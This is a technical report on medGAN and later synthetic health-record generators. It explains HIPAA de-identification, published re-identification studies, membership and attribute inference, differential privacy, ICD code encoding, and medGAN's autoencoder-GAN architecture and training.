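# medGAN and its successors: synthetic patient records without a formal privacy guarantee

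## Patient records, synthetic data and the missing guarantee

medGAN, short for medical generative adversarial network, is a machine-learning model that learns from real patient records and produces artificial ones. Choi, Biswal and colleagues (2017), in *Generating Multi-label Discrete Patient Records using Generative Adversarial Networks*, introduced it as a way to share data that resemble patients' histories without handing over the histories themselves. Those histories are electronic health records (EHRs), which care providers store as diagnoses, drugs, procedures, measurements and notes. medGAN works on a simplified version, with one row of numbers per patient and one column for each diagnosis or treatment code. Choi and colleagues ran experiments to see how much an attacker could learn about real patients from the output, and they judged the risk limited. They proved nothing about it.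 Much of what followed shares that gap. Of the five generators that Yan, Yan and colleagues (2022), in *A Multifaceted benchmarking of synthetic electronic health record generation models*, compared, only one has a component added for privacy.

### Why records stay where they are

Electronic health record (EHR) data have helped researchers study the causes of disease, tailor treatment to patients and check the safety of care, yet they rarely leave the organisation that collected them. Requests for the data go through a legal department and an ethics board, whose review can take months and may end in a refusal. In the United States, the main federal constraint is the Privacy Rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA), which protects health information that identifies a person or could reasonably be used to do so. According to the US Department of Health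 and Human Services' *Guidance Regarding Methods for De-identification of Protected Health Information*, the rule covers a hospital bill but not a health plan's report that the average age of its members is 45.

Once a hospital has de-identified its records, the Privacy Rule no longer restricts what it does with them. The hospital can have an expert determine that the risk of identification is "very small", or it can follow the Safe Harbor method and remove 18 kinds of identifier, including names, record numbers, dates more exact than the year and most of the postal code. The current list is in *Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures of protected health information* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. The list does not name diagnosis codes, and medGAN's rows consist almost entirely of such codes. HHS acknowledges that both methods leave some risk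 of identification.

The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney showed in 1997 that this risk was real. In *Only You, Your Doctor, and Many Others May Know*, she recounts that Massachusetts planned to share medical data on state employees without names but with date of birth, sex and five-digit postal code. With 365 days, two sexes and about 78 years of life, there are 56,940 combinations, while an average postal code holds about 25,000 people, so many of them would be the only person with their combination. Sweeney bought the Cambridge voter list for $20, found one voter who matched the published birth date and address of the governor, William Weld, and used the match to find his record in the medical data. Privacy researchers call this a linkage attack, because the attacker joins an anonymous record to a named one through the values they share.

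Diagnosis codes can also help identify patients. Washington State sold a file of its 648,384 hospitalisations in 2011 for $50, and Sweeney compared it with newspaper stories about people who had been hospitalised. She translated each story into codes from ICD-9, the version of the International Classification of Diseases that hospitals then used. For a road accident, she searched for codes beginning with E81 or E82, which narrowed the file to 5,232 records before she considered age, sex or hospital. For 35 of 81 stories, exactly one record fitted, and a third party confirmed every match. This result does not measure how often Safe Harbor fails, because the Washington file gave five-digit postal codes and ages in months, and HIPAA does not bind states that collect such data. But stricter removal of identifiers does not eliminate the problem. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI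 That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards* (2026) describes how a rare diagnosis, a named clinic and a service date can together single out a child with cancer even after every listed identifier has been removed.

Gadotti, Rocher and colleagues (2024), in *Anonymization*, trace this general weakness to uniqueness. When a dataset has many columns, the possible combinations of values far outnumber the people, so almost every row is unique. The classic remedy, *k*-anonymity, blurs or deletes values until each person matches at least *k* − 1 others on every attribute an attacker might know. This is workable for age, sex and district, but with as few as 10 to 15 such attributes, even *k* = 2 makes the data much less useful. The smallest of medGAN's three datasets has 569 columns. The order of events can also identify people, and *What is the patient re-identification risk from using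 de-identified clinical free text*, a review, lists unique sequences of events among the main routes to re-identification. medGAN's rows keep the combination of events but not their order.

### Synthetic records and the intuition behind them

De-identified datasets contain an edited version of each patient's row. The makers of a synthetic dataset instead fit a model to all the rows and publish only new rows drawn from it. No generated record corresponds to one patient, so a linkage attack seems to have nothing to link. Choi and colleagues offer this as an intuition. They note that de-identified data often keep a one-to-one mapping to the original records, whereas with medGAN the mapping "is not explicit", which seems to imply better privacy, but they immediately raise the question of how to evaluate it. Others have been less careful. Stadler, Oprisanu and Troncoso (2020), in *Synthetic Data*,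 collect cases in which vendors and researchers treat the artificial origin of the records as enough protection.

The rest of this report tests this intuition. A generator could memorise its training data and return a stored patient's record each time someone asks for a new one. Every record would be synthetic in the sense that a model produced it, but it would also be a real person's. Actual generators fall somewhere between this extreme and a model that has learned only general patterns, and a hospital cannot tell from the word "synthetic" where its own generator falls.

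### Generative adversarial networks

A GAN consists of two neural networks. The generator turns random numbers into artificial records. The discriminator takes in a record, real or artificial, and returns the probability that it is real. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, who invented the method, compared the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police, each of whom improves because the other does. The training algorithm adjusts the discriminator to make its probabilities more accurate, then adjusts the generator to make the discriminator err, and goes on alternating. In symbols:

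$$\min_G \max_D V(D,G) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

Here $x$ is a real record, $z$ is a list of random numbers, $G(z)$ is the artificial record that the generator makes from them, $D$ is the discriminator's probability that a record is real, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average. The first term, the average of $\log D(x)$ over real records, reaches its maximum of zero when the discriminator gives every real record a probability of 1. The second term reaches zero when the discriminator gives every artificial record a probability of 0. So $\max_D$ means choosing the discriminator that best separates the two kinds of record. The generator affects only the second term, and $\min_G$ means choosing the generator that lowers this term by making artificial records that receive high probabilities. The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) on GANs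 calls the game minimax because the minimisation is the outer loop and the maximisation is the inner one.

Some numbers help. A discriminator that gives 0.9 to every real record and 0.1 to every artificial one scores $\log 0.9 + \log 0.9 \approx -0.21$. If it can do no better than guess, it gives 0.5 to everything and scores $-\log 4 \approx -1.39$. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that the second situation is where the ideal game ends. For a fixed generator with output distribution $p_g$, the best discriminator is

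$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x) + p_g(x)}$$

Substituting this into $V$ gives $-\log 4$ plus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence between $p_{\text{data}}$ and $p_g$, which is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The best generator therefore reproduces the data distribution exactly. The proof assumes networks that can represent any function, which real networks cannot.

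The GAN objective has no term for privacy. In training, $p_{\text{data}}$ is in effect a finite file of patient records, so by the theorem the ideal generator memorises the file and returns each record with equal probability. Limited network size and unfinished training keep an actual GAN from reaching this optimum, but the formula does not show how far from it the GAN remains.

Two training failures, overfitting and mode collapse, matter for privacy. A model overfits when it fits its training records more closely than fresh records from the same population, and an attacker can look for that gap. Gadotti and colleagues cite a formal result that the degree of overfitting sets a lower bound on how well such attacks can perform. Mode collapse occurs when the generator maps many random inputs to the same few outputs, so the artificial patients lose their variety.

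### What an attacker could learn

A hypothetical patient, Anna, has a record with the ICD-9 codes for congestive heart failure (428.0), high blood pressure (401.9) and HIV (042). Her hospital trains a generator on its patients' records and publishes the generated records.

Identity disclosure happens when someone links a released record to Anna by name, as Sweeney did with Weld. With synthetic data, this requires a generated row close enough to Anna's own to contain her details.

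Attribute inference requires the attacker to know only part of a record, so Choi and colleagues thought it the more pressing danger for medGAN. A colleague who knows about Anna's heart failure and blood pressure might look up the artificial patients who have both codes, see that they tend to have 042 as well, and conclude that Anna does too. Attribute inference is also the hardest of the three to interpret. If most people with some condition take a certain drug, anyone can guess that Anna takes it, whether or not the hospital used her record. A fair test has to subtract what can be guessed from knowledge about people in general before attributing a leak to the generator.

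Membership inference, which the medGAN paper calls presence disclosure, means working out whether a particular patient's record was in the training data. The attacker already holds much or all of that record, and what the attacker gains by establishing membership depends on who else is in the data. Suppose the generator was trained only on patients of an HIV clinic, and the attacker's copy of a patient's record comes from her cardiologist and has no HIV code in it. If the attacker can establish that she was in the training data, the attacker learns her HIV diagnosis. Membership in a mixed dataset reveals much less, as Choi and colleagues point out. Their heart-failure data had about nine comparison patients for each case, so membership alone would put the chance of heart failure at about one in ten.

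Neither removing identifiers nor generating new text reliably prevents membership attacks. *De-identification is not enough* (2024) reports considerable success in attacking a classifier trained on de-identified clinical notes. The attack remained a problem when a GPT model wrote new notes from key phrases in the old ones. This second result applies less directly to medGAN, because each new note was derived from one real note, a mapping that medGAN avoids.

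### Differential privacy

What a fair test needs is a comparison between two worlds, one in which the hospital used Anna's record and one in which it did not. Differential privacy, which Dwork and colleagues proposed in 2006, turns the comparison into a definition. Let $M$ be a randomised procedure that takes in a dataset and releases something, for instance "train a generator and publish 10,000 records from it". Let $D$ and $D'$ be two datasets that differ in one person's record. (Here $D$ is a dataset and no longer the discriminator.) The procedure satisfies $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set $S$ of possible outputs,

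$$P[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

Adding or removing Anna's record can multiply the probability of any release by the hospital by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, apart from a small allowance $\delta$. Gadotti and colleagues report a proposal that safe values of $\varepsilon$ should not exceed $\ln 3$, about 1.1, which corresponds to a factor of 3. At $\varepsilon = 10$ the factor is about 22,000, and the definition guarantees almost nothing. $\delta$ should be well below one divided by the number of patients, because a procedure that published Anna's whole record with probability $\delta$, and nothing otherwise, would satisfy the definition.

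The inequality limits membership inference. Let $S$ be all the outputs that would lead an attacker to declare Anna a member. The left side is then the chance of a correct accusation, and the probability on the right is the chance of a false one. With $\varepsilon = \ln 3$ and a negligible $\delta$, an attacker who wrongly accuses 1% of non-members can catch at most 3% of members. This limit holds whatever the attacker's method or prior knowledge, so it covers attacks that nobody has invented yet. It also covers anything that anyone later computes from the release. The definition does not prevent guesses based on general knowledge, since those work just as well without Anna's record.

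### A proof and a failed attack

In an experiment, the tester picks an attack, decides what the attacker knows, runs the attack against a generator and measures how often it succeeds. A successful attack proves a leak, but a failed one shows only that this attack, with this knowledge, did not work on this dataset. A better attack may still work on the same records. A successful attack therefore gives a lower bound on the true $\varepsilon$, while a proof gives an upper bound. Average success rates can also hide leaks. Gadotti and colleagues stress that an attack may do poorly on the typical record and still identify a few members with confidence, often people with rare or atypical data.

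A privacy proof covers the algorithm as its designers specified it. Stadler and colleagues examined existing implementations of two differentially private generators and found choices in the code that broke the guarantee. A proof with a large $\varepsilon$ may guarantee almost nothing, while a small $\varepsilon$ usually reduces accuracy. For these reasons, Gadotti and colleagues recommend using formal methods and attacks together.

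medGAN comes with only the experiments. Choi and colleagues call their privacy study a "formal assessment", but what they did was define two risks and measure them, citing the difficulty of an analytic proof and the common practice among statisticians who work on disclosure. Their training algorithm starts from random values and draws patients in random batches, so two runs give different generators, yet no step in it limits how far one patient's record can move the result. (DP-SGD, a later section's subject, adds such a step.) Nobody has therefore shown the inequality to hold for medGAN at any useful $\varepsilon$. It does not follow that medGAN leaks. The case for its safety is only as good as the attacks that people have tried on it, and a hospital that has published the records cannot take them back when someone finds a stronger one.

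## Turning a patient's history into a vector of codes

Before a hospital trains a generator, someone has to decide which codes get a column and what each cell records. These choices limit what the generator can learn and determine how many patients have a unique row.

### The structure of ICD codes

An ICD-9 code has three to five characters. The first three give a category, and any digits after the point narrow it down. For example, 428 is heart failure, 428.0 is congestive heart failure, and 428.23 is a chronic form of heart failure that has suddenly worsened. Some categories, such as 042 for HIV, have no subdivisions. American hospitals and doctors recorded diagnoses this way from 1979 until October 1, 2015, when every organisation under HIPAA had to move to ICD-10, according to the CDC's *International Classification of Diseases, (ICD-10-CM/PCS) Transition*.

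ICD-10 codes have up to seven characters and begin with a letter. The American Medical Association (2014), in *The Differences Between ICD-9 and ICD-10*, builds one up step by step. S52 is a fracture of the forearm, S52.5 places it at the lower end of the radius, S52.52 makes it a torus fracture (a buckling of the bone), S52.521 puts it in the right arm, and the final A in S52.521A marks the first visit for a closed fracture. An ICD-9 code for a burned arm did not specify which arm. A single ICD-10 code can also record two facts that used to need separate codes, such as the location and stage of a pressure ulcer. The extra detail raised the number of diagnosis codes from about 13,000 to about 68,000.

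The catalogue also changes every year. ACDIS's *ICD-10-CM code set for fiscal year 2027 released*, a notice from an American association of clinical documentation specialists, lists 190 new codes and 30 deletions that took effect on October 1, 2026. A table built from many years of records therefore contains the same illness under different codes. If each raw code has its own column, a patient's heart failure moves from one column to another in October 2015, and a generator receives no indication that the change was clerical.

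### Grouping the codes

The larger problem with raw codes is that many of them are very rare. Kampf, Kraska and Prokosch's *An Analysis of Erlangen University Hospital's Billing Data on Utility-Based De-Identification* covers 423,087 patients whom the German hospital treated between 2004 and 2017. Of the 12,652 distinct diagnoses, 3,351 (26.5%) occurred in only one patient each. The column for such a code has a single 1 and contains no general pattern, so the generator can either ignore it or learn something about that one patient.

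Builders of these generators therefore group codes first, a step Yan and colleagues describe as a convention. The simplest method is to cut every ICD-9 code after its third character, as Choi and colleagues did with one of their datasets. This needs no lookup table, but the groups follow the catalogue's layout, which does not always suit a researcher. Category 250, for instance, combines type 1 and type 2 diabetes, which have different causes and treatments.

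For their other two datasets, Choi and colleagues grouped diagnoses with the Clinical Classifications Software (CCS), a scheme from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ). According to the National Library of Medicine, it has 285 diagnosis categories and 231 procedure categories, with no overlap between them. The scheme is meant to have categories that make clinical sense and are few enough for descriptive statistics, according to AHRQ's *Clinical Classifications Software (CCS) for ICD-9-CM*. AHRQ's *Clinical Classifications Software Refined (CCSR) for ICD-10-CM Diagnoses* groups more than 70,000 codes from the newer catalogue into over 530 categories. AHRQ's *Clinical Classifications Software Refined (CCSR) for ICD-10-PCS Procedures* groups more than 80,000 hospital procedure codes into over 320 categories.

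Yan and colleagues used phecodes instead. Each phecode groups the billing codes for one condition. Geneticists use phecodes in phenome-wide association studies, which search many diseases at once for links to a gene. Both ICD-9 and ICD-10 codes map to phecodes, so a history that spans the 2015 switch between them fits in one set of columns.

Drugs and procedures need the same treatment. Choi and colleagues reduced prescriptions to the drug groups of a commercial classification, the Generic Product Identifier. Yan and colleagues reduced them to active ingredients, so that different strengths and brands of one medicine share a column. They also grouped CPT codes, which American doctors use to bill for procedures, into broad categories. After this grouping, their file from the University of Washington's health system had 1,736 phecodes, 860 ingredients and only 66 kinds of procedure. They also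 dropped every feature with 20 or fewer occurrences, so a patient with a very rare disease stays in the data but the record of that disease is removed.

### From three visits to one row

Anna, the hypothetical patient from the previous section, made three visits. In March 2009 her doctor recorded high blood pressure (401.9), HIV (042) and raised blood fats (272.4). In November 2010 the doctor recorded high blood pressure again, and congestive heart failure (428.0). Two months later a hospital admitted her because the heart failure had suddenly worsened (428.23). It also recorded acute kidney failure (584.9) and, for the third time, high blood pressure. Keeping only the first three characters of each code reduces these eight entries to five categories.

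Let $\mathcal{C}$ be the list of codes that have a column and $|\mathcal{C}|$ its length. Choi and colleagues define two kinds of code vector. In a binary vector, $\mathbf{x} \in \{0,1\}^{|\mathcal{C}|}$, position $i$ holds 1 if code $i$ occurs anywhere in the patient's record. In a count vector, $\mathbf{x} \in \mathbb{Z}_+^{|\mathcal{C}|}$, it holds the number of times the code occurs. Here are six of Anna's columns:

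| | 042 HIV | 250 diabetes | 272 blood fats | 401 high blood pressure | 428 heart failure | 584 acute kidney failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Count | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Neither row shows that the kidney failure came after the heart failure, that the first two visits were twenty months apart and the last two only two months apart, or which diagnoses were recorded at the same visit. A researcher could not use such data to find out whether failing hearts damage kidneys. Cutting the codes to three characters merged 428.0 with 428.23, so both rows lose the sudden worsening, and the binary row also loses the fact that heart failure appeared twice. A zero means only that nobody recorded the code, so Anna may have diabetes that no one has coded.

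Counting repeated codes makes the data more useful. Tamersoy, Loukides and colleagues point out in *Anonymization of Administrative Billing Codes with Repeated Diagnoses Through Censoring* that a code in a patient's file may be an administrative error, or a first guess that a specialist later refined, and that researchers build more accurate models when they can see repeats. The doctor who advised Choi and colleagues also found it easier to judge whether a record was realistic from counts than from zeros and ones. But counts are harder to learn, because the generator has to get the numbers right as well as which codes occur together.

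### The three datasets

Choi and colleagues worked with ten years of records from the Palo Alto Medical Foundation (PAMF), part of the Californian provider Sutter Health, with 18 months of records from a Sutter study of heart failure, and with MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive care patients. They used only the diagnoses from MIMIC-III, but also included drugs and procedures from the two Sutter datasets.

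| Dataset | Patients | Codes | Mean codes per patient | Most for one patient | Vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sutter PAMF | 258,559 | 615 | 38.37 | 198 | Binary |
| MIMIC-III | 46,520 | 1,071 | 11.27 | 90 | Binary |
| Sutter heart failure | 30,738 | 569 | 53.02 | 871 | Count |

One heart failure patient has 871 codes in a file with only 569 columns, so the figures in that row must include repeats.

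MIMIC-III is almost empty. The share of cells that hold a 1 is

$$\frac{11.27}{1071} \approx 0.0105$$

or about one in a hundred. (If 11.27 also includes repeats, the share is lower still.) The whole table has 49.8 million cells and roughly 524,000 ones. A generator that returned nothing but zeros would get about 99% of the cells right, so accuracy per cell is useless as a measure of quality. The PAMF file is fuller, at 6.2%. Yan and colleagues' Washington data are about as sparse as MIMIC-III, with a median of 30 codes per patient across 2,662 columns. The ones are also unevenly spread, since a few diagnoses, such as high blood pressure, are far more common than the rest.

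### Combinations that belong to one person

Although each row contains few ones, most patients' rows are unique, even after codes are grouped to three characters. In *GAN-Leaks*, a study of membership inference against generators, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2020) prepared MIMIC-III in the same way as Choi and colleagues and then filtered out repeated vectors, which left 41,307 of 46,520 rows. If they kept one copy of each repeated row, the 5,213 rows they removed can match at most 5,213 of those remaining, so at least 36,094 patients (78%) have a unique row. If they discarded every copy, the figure is 41,307 (89%). A generator that memorises a row from such a file has therefore usually memorised the record of one particular patient.

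A row that is unique among 46,520 patients might still have a match in a larger population. Loukides, Denny and Malin (2010), in *The disclosure of diagnosis codes can breach research participants' privacy*, tested this by comparing the diagnosis codes of 2,800 Vanderbilt patients in a genetic study with those of 1.2 million patients. Bradley Malin later co-wrote the medGAN paper. The codes singled out more than 96% of the 2,800. Replacing codes with more general ones improved protection by less than 2%, and preventing re-identification by deletion would have required removing over 99% of the three-digit codes.

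To identify a patient, an attacker must already know the person's diagnoses as the hospital coded them, so this does not mean that a stranger could name 96% of the patients. Tamersoy and colleagues suggest that the attacker might be an employee with access to the hospital's records, a neighbour or coworker, or someone who links hospital discharge data to voter lists, much as Sweeney did. For most people, the possible attackers are few but include people they know.

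Although grouping does so little here, it works very well for a single diagnosis. Kampf and colleagues counted the combinations of sex, age, diagnosis and diagnosis type (primary or secondary) that occurred in only one Erlangen patient, and found 287,733. Using ten-year age bands and three-character codes cut this to 5,835, and leaving out the diagnosis type cut it to 2,413. Replacing each code with its group in the ICD-10 hierarchy, so that G44.311 became "episodic and paroxysmal disorders", then left 206 unique combinations. Using whole chapters, such as diseases of the nervous system, left 14. When they kept only the first letter of the code, every letter covered at least 202 patients, but they judged that such data would be of little or no use for research.

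Those counts cover one diagnosis at a time, but a code vector holds all of a patient's diagnoses, so the problem of many columns that Gadotti and colleagues describe returns. Real illnesses cluster, but even CCS's 285 diagnosis categories allow about $2 \times 10^{19}$ combinations of eleven. Coarser columns make some combinations common, mostly short ones, so a patient whose only entry is high blood pressure will have the same vector as many others. A patient with fifteen assorted diagnoses will probably still have a unique vector at any level of grouping that leaves the data useful.

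Counting repeated codes makes patients easier to single out. Tamersoy and colleagues used only four very common categories (diabetes, disorders of blood fats, high blood pressure and back pain), whereas a medGAN row has hundreds of columns. They counted how often each category occurred in the records of 2,676 patients from a genetic study. More than 9% of these patients had counts that no one else among 301,423 patients could match. The researchers then trimmed the counts until each record fitted at least five people in that population. This removed 4.6% of the codes on average when no count exceeded three, and 21.3% when counts went up to ten.

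### Ordered sequences of events

The alternative to flattening the history is to keep it as an ordered sequence of tokens, each standing for one clinical event from a fixed vocabulary. Researchers increasingly do this, according to Stibbe, Ramnarayan and Faisal (2026) in *Synthetic EHR Generators Should Be Audited Like LLMs*. To prepare MIMIC-IV, the successor to MIMIC-III, in this way, they first converted it to the Medical Event Data Standard (MEDS), a common format that lists a patient's events, each with a time, a code and, where there is one, a measured value. Their vocabulary has 4,511 tokens. This encoding would keep all eight of Anna's entries in order, and also the gaps between her visits if it has tokens for time.

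The histories vary widely in length. Among 28,560 patients whom Stibbe and colleagues set aside for testing, the median was 340 tokens, the mean 1,267 and the longest 96,689. Their model could take in 2,048 tokens at once, and 14% of the histories were longer, so even this encoding does not let a model process every patient's full history.

Dated sequences allow more realistic records because a generator can learn that one disease tends to follow another, or that a drug comes after the diagnosis that calls for it. A code vector does not record this order. But the added detail also makes patients easier to single out. One can always compute a count vector from a dated sequence, and a binary vector from a count vector, so a patient who is unique in a coarser form is also unique in the finer ones. The reverse does not hold, since two patients who both have Anna's count vector may still differ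 in the order of their visits. Sequences also suit models that continue a text (a later section compares them), and such a model, given the first part of a real patient's history, may reproduce the rest.

A privacy test can miss leaks from sequential patient records if it flattens the sequences. Stibbe and colleagues compared how the developers of four sequence generators tested for membership inference. For one of these generators, CEHR-GPT, the test reduced each patient to a single row with age, sex, race and a binary value for each code, then measured distances between rows. Flattening the records this way removed visit boundaries, the order of events, the time between them and the number of repeats, so the test could not have detected a leak that shows only in the order of events.

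## Building and training medGAN

A code vector such as Anna's contains only whole numbers, which GANs do not handle well because the generator learns from gradients. After the generator produces a record, the training program calculates how the discriminator's score would change if each number in the record were slightly higher or lower, then traces the effect back through the network to decide how to adjust each weight. This works only if small changes in the weights cause small changes in the record.

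### Why rounding stops the learning

If the generator's raw output for heart failure is 0.30 and a final step rounds it to 0, adjusting a weight might raise the raw output to 0.31, which also rounds to 0. The discriminator's score does not change, so the gradient is zero. Kusner and Hernández-Lobato make the general point in *GANS for Sequences of Discrete Elements with the Gumbel-softmax Distribution* (2016) that when the data are discrete, the gradients that reach the generator are always zero.

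Leaving out the rounding during training causes a different problem. Real records contain only zeros and ones, so the discriminator can reject an artificial record just because it contains a 0.30, without learning which diagnoses belong together. *DogLayout* (2024), a paper on generating layouts, describes both problems. *Deep Generative Models for Discrete Genotype Simulation* (2025) describes a GAN for two-valued data that worked even though its discriminator received values between 0 and 1, which were rounded at a cutoff of 0.5 only after training. Similar cutoffs worked less well on genotypes, which take three values.

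The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* lists three ways to train a GAN to generate discrete data. The first trains the generator by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and needs no gradient through the record. The second replaces the discrete choice with a smooth approximation such as Gumbel-softmax. The third has the generator produce continuous values, which another component decodes into discrete ones. Choi and colleagues chose the third. They objected to reinforcement learning because its gradient estimates vary widely from sample to sample, and to Gumbel-softmax because it approximates the choice of one item from a list, whereas a patient has many codes at once and may have some of them several times.

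### The autoencoder

medGAN's decoder comes from an autoencoder, a pair of networks that learn to compress records and rebuild them. The encoder turns a record into a short list of numbers, and the decoder tries to recover the record from the list. In medGAN each has a single layer, and the list has 128 numbers. For binary records the two compute

$$\mathbf{h} = \tanh(W_e\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_e), \qquad \mathbf{x}' = \sigma(W_d\mathbf{h} + \mathbf{b}_d)$$

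where $\mathbf{x}$ is the code vector, $\mathbf{h}$ its compressed form and $\mathbf{x}'$ the rebuilt record. Training adjusts the weights $W$ and $\mathbf{b}$. The function $\tanh$ squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1, and the sigmoid $\sigma$ squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1. For counts, both networks use the rectified linear unit (ReLU) instead, which turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves positive ones alone, so the output can be as large as a count needs to be.

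Each MIMIC-III row has 1,071 columns, about eight for each number in the compressed form. The autoencoder therefore works best when it uses regularities in the data, such as the tendency of high blood pressure and heart failure to occur together.

The training program measures the error for binary records with cross-entropy. For a batch of $m$ records it is

$$-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{|\mathcal{C}|}\left[x_{ij}\log x'_{ij} + (1-x_{ij})\log(1-x'_{ij})\right]$$

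Choi and colleagues print the error formula without the minus sign. If Anna has heart failure and the decoder returns 0.9 for it, that cell adds $-\log 0.9 \approx 0.11$ to the error. If the decoder returns 0.1, the cell adds 2.30. A builder has to sum this error over the columns, not average it. According to a code comment in PyHealth, an open-source library for machine learning on health data that includes a version of medGAN, averaging dilutes the signal when most cells are empty.

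For count records the error is the squared difference,

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\lVert\mathbf{x}_i-\mathbf{x}'_i\rVert_2^2$$

Rebuilding Anna's three entries for high blood pressure as 2.5 gives a squared error of 0.25. Rebuilding another patient's 40 entries as 30 gives a squared error of 100, so patients with long histories influence a count autoencoder far more than patients with short ones. Choi and colleagues also tried a denoising autoencoder, which learns to rebuild records from deliberately damaged copies, and saw no clear improvement.

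### The generator

The generator takes 128 random numbers drawn from a normal distribution and passes them through two layers of 128 units each. It outputs 128 numbers in the same format as the encoder's compressed records, and the decoder expands them into a complete record. Every step from the random numbers to the record is continuous, so the discriminator's gradient can pass back through the decoder to the generator. The discriminator receives only complete records, both real records $\mathbf{x}$ and generated records $Dec(G(\mathbf{z}))$.

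The decoder still outputs fractions. Choi and colleagues tried rounding them before they reached the discriminator, but the generated records then did worse in the prediction test described below, so they rounded only the finished records. The discriminator can therefore still use the fractions to tell generated records from real ones. This is probably harder than in an ordinary GAN, because pre-training has already pushed the decoder's outputs towards 0 and 1.

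A second difficulty was that the discriminator kept overpowering the generator after a few iterations. Updating the generator more often than the discriminator made the results worse. The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* argues against weakening the discriminator, since a GAN works by estimating how likely a record is under the real data compared with the generator, and only a strong discriminator estimates this ratio correctly. Choi and colleagues therefore made the generator learn more efficiently. Its layer $k$ computes

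$$\mathbf{x}_k = \text{ReLU}(BN_k(W_k\mathbf{x}_{k-1})) + \mathbf{x}_{k-1}$$

The last term is a shortcut connection, which adds the layer's input to its output. The layer then needs to learn only a correction to its input, and part of the gradient passes through the addition unchanged. The input and output must have the same length to be added, so the random list and the layers all have 128 numbers. The output layer uses $\tanh$ instead of ReLU to match the encoder, whose outputs always lie between −1 and 1. But in PyHealth's code, the output layer's shortcut adds the input after the $\tanh$, so the generator's output can fall outside that range, and the decoder has to adapt.

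$BN_k$ is batch normalisation. For each unit in the layer, it subtracts the unit's average over the batch and divides by its standard deviation, then applies a scale and a shift that the network learns. This keeps the numbers entering each layer in a steady range, but it also makes the output for each record depend on the other records in the batch. The tutorial shows two batches of 16 generated images, one tinted orange and the other green, because the averages had shifted between batches. With $m$ records in a batch, the random error in a batch average is about $1/\sqrt{m}$ of a standard deviation, which is 25% for 16 records and 3% for the 1,000 that medGAN uses.

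### Minibatch averaging

Neither the decoder nor the shortcuts prevent mode collapse, the loss of variety among a generator's outputs. In *Improved Techniques for Training GANs* (2016), Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues trace collapse to a discriminator that judges each example separately. Its gradients push every output towards whatever point currently looks most realistic, and nothing pushes the outputs apart. Their remedy, minibatch discrimination, measures how close each example is to the others in its batch and gives the discriminator the result. *PacGAN* (2017) similarly has the discriminator judge several samples jointly, because a lack of diversity is easier to detect in a set of samples than in one.

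medGAN uses something simpler. The program averages the batch, column by column, and attaches the average to every record before the discriminator receives it. Here is a batch of four real records over three codes:

| | 401 high blood pressure | 428 heart failure | 042 HIV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Patient 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Patient 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Patient 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

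If the generator collapses and returns four copies of (1, 0, 0), each copy is plausible on its own, since patients 2 and 4 have exactly that row. A discriminator that receives single records must give the copies the same score as those two patients. With the average attached, patient 2 becomes (1, 0, 0, 0.75, 0.25, 0.25) while each copy becomes (1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0), so the discriminator can distinguish them. To raise its score, the generator has to produce some patients with heart failure and some with HIV.

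For binary records, the average estimates how common each code is, and for counts, it estimates the mean number of occurrences. In both cases, it contains no information about which codes occur together. A batch of (1, 1, 1), (1, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0) has the same average as the real batch above, although every real patient has one or two of the three diseases. The discriminator can detect wrong combinations only from the individual records.

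The estimate needs a large batch. If one patient in a hundred has a code, a batch of 100 real records contains no cases 37% of the time, while a batch of 1,000 contains about ten. Choi and colleagues therefore recommend larger batches than usual. The method adds no settings to tune and almost no training time, but it makes the discriminator's output for one patient depend on everyone else in the batch, which complicates DP-SGD, as a later section explains.

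### The training algorithm

Training has two phases. In the first, the program repeatedly draws a random batch of real records and adjusts the encoder and decoder to lower the reconstruction error. In the second, it repeats the following steps.

1. Draw 1,000 real records $\mathbf{x}_i$ and 1,000 lists of random numbers $\mathbf{z}_i$. Turn each list into an artificial record $\tilde{\mathbf{x}}_i = Dec(G(\mathbf{z}_i))$, and compute the average $\mathbf{a}$ of the real batch and the average $\tilde{\mathbf{a}}$ of the artificial one.
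2. Adjust the discriminator to raise the mean of $\log D(\mathbf{x}_i,\mathbf{a})$ over the real records plus the mean of $\log(1 - D(\tilde{\mathbf{x}}_i,\tilde{\mathbf{a}}))$ over the artificial ones.
3. Do steps 1 and 2 again with fresh batches, so that the discriminator gets two updates.
4. Draw 1,000 new lists of random numbers, turn them into records, and adjust the generator and the decoder together to raise the mean of $\log D(\tilde{\mathbf{x}}_i,\tilde{\mathbf{a}})$.

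Under the original formula, step 4 would lower $\log(1 - D)$. Both versions reward the generator for records that the discriminator accepts, but they differ early in training, when the discriminator rejects almost everything. At $D = 0.01$, the slope of $\log(1 - D)$ is about −1 and the slope of $\log D$ is 100, so using $\log D$ gives the generator a much stronger signal. Choi and colleagues found the $\log D$ version significantly more stable.

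Step 4 also fine-tunes the decoder, which in effect becomes the generator's last layer and starts with useful weights. According to Yan and colleagues, several later generators use medGAN's design with a different objective.

The discriminator has two hidden layers of 256 and 128 units. Choi and colleagues trained for 1,000 epochs (passes through the training records) using the Adam optimiser with a learning rate of 0.001. PyHealth trains less by default, with batches of 512, one discriminator update per step and 200 epochs after 100 epochs of pre-training.

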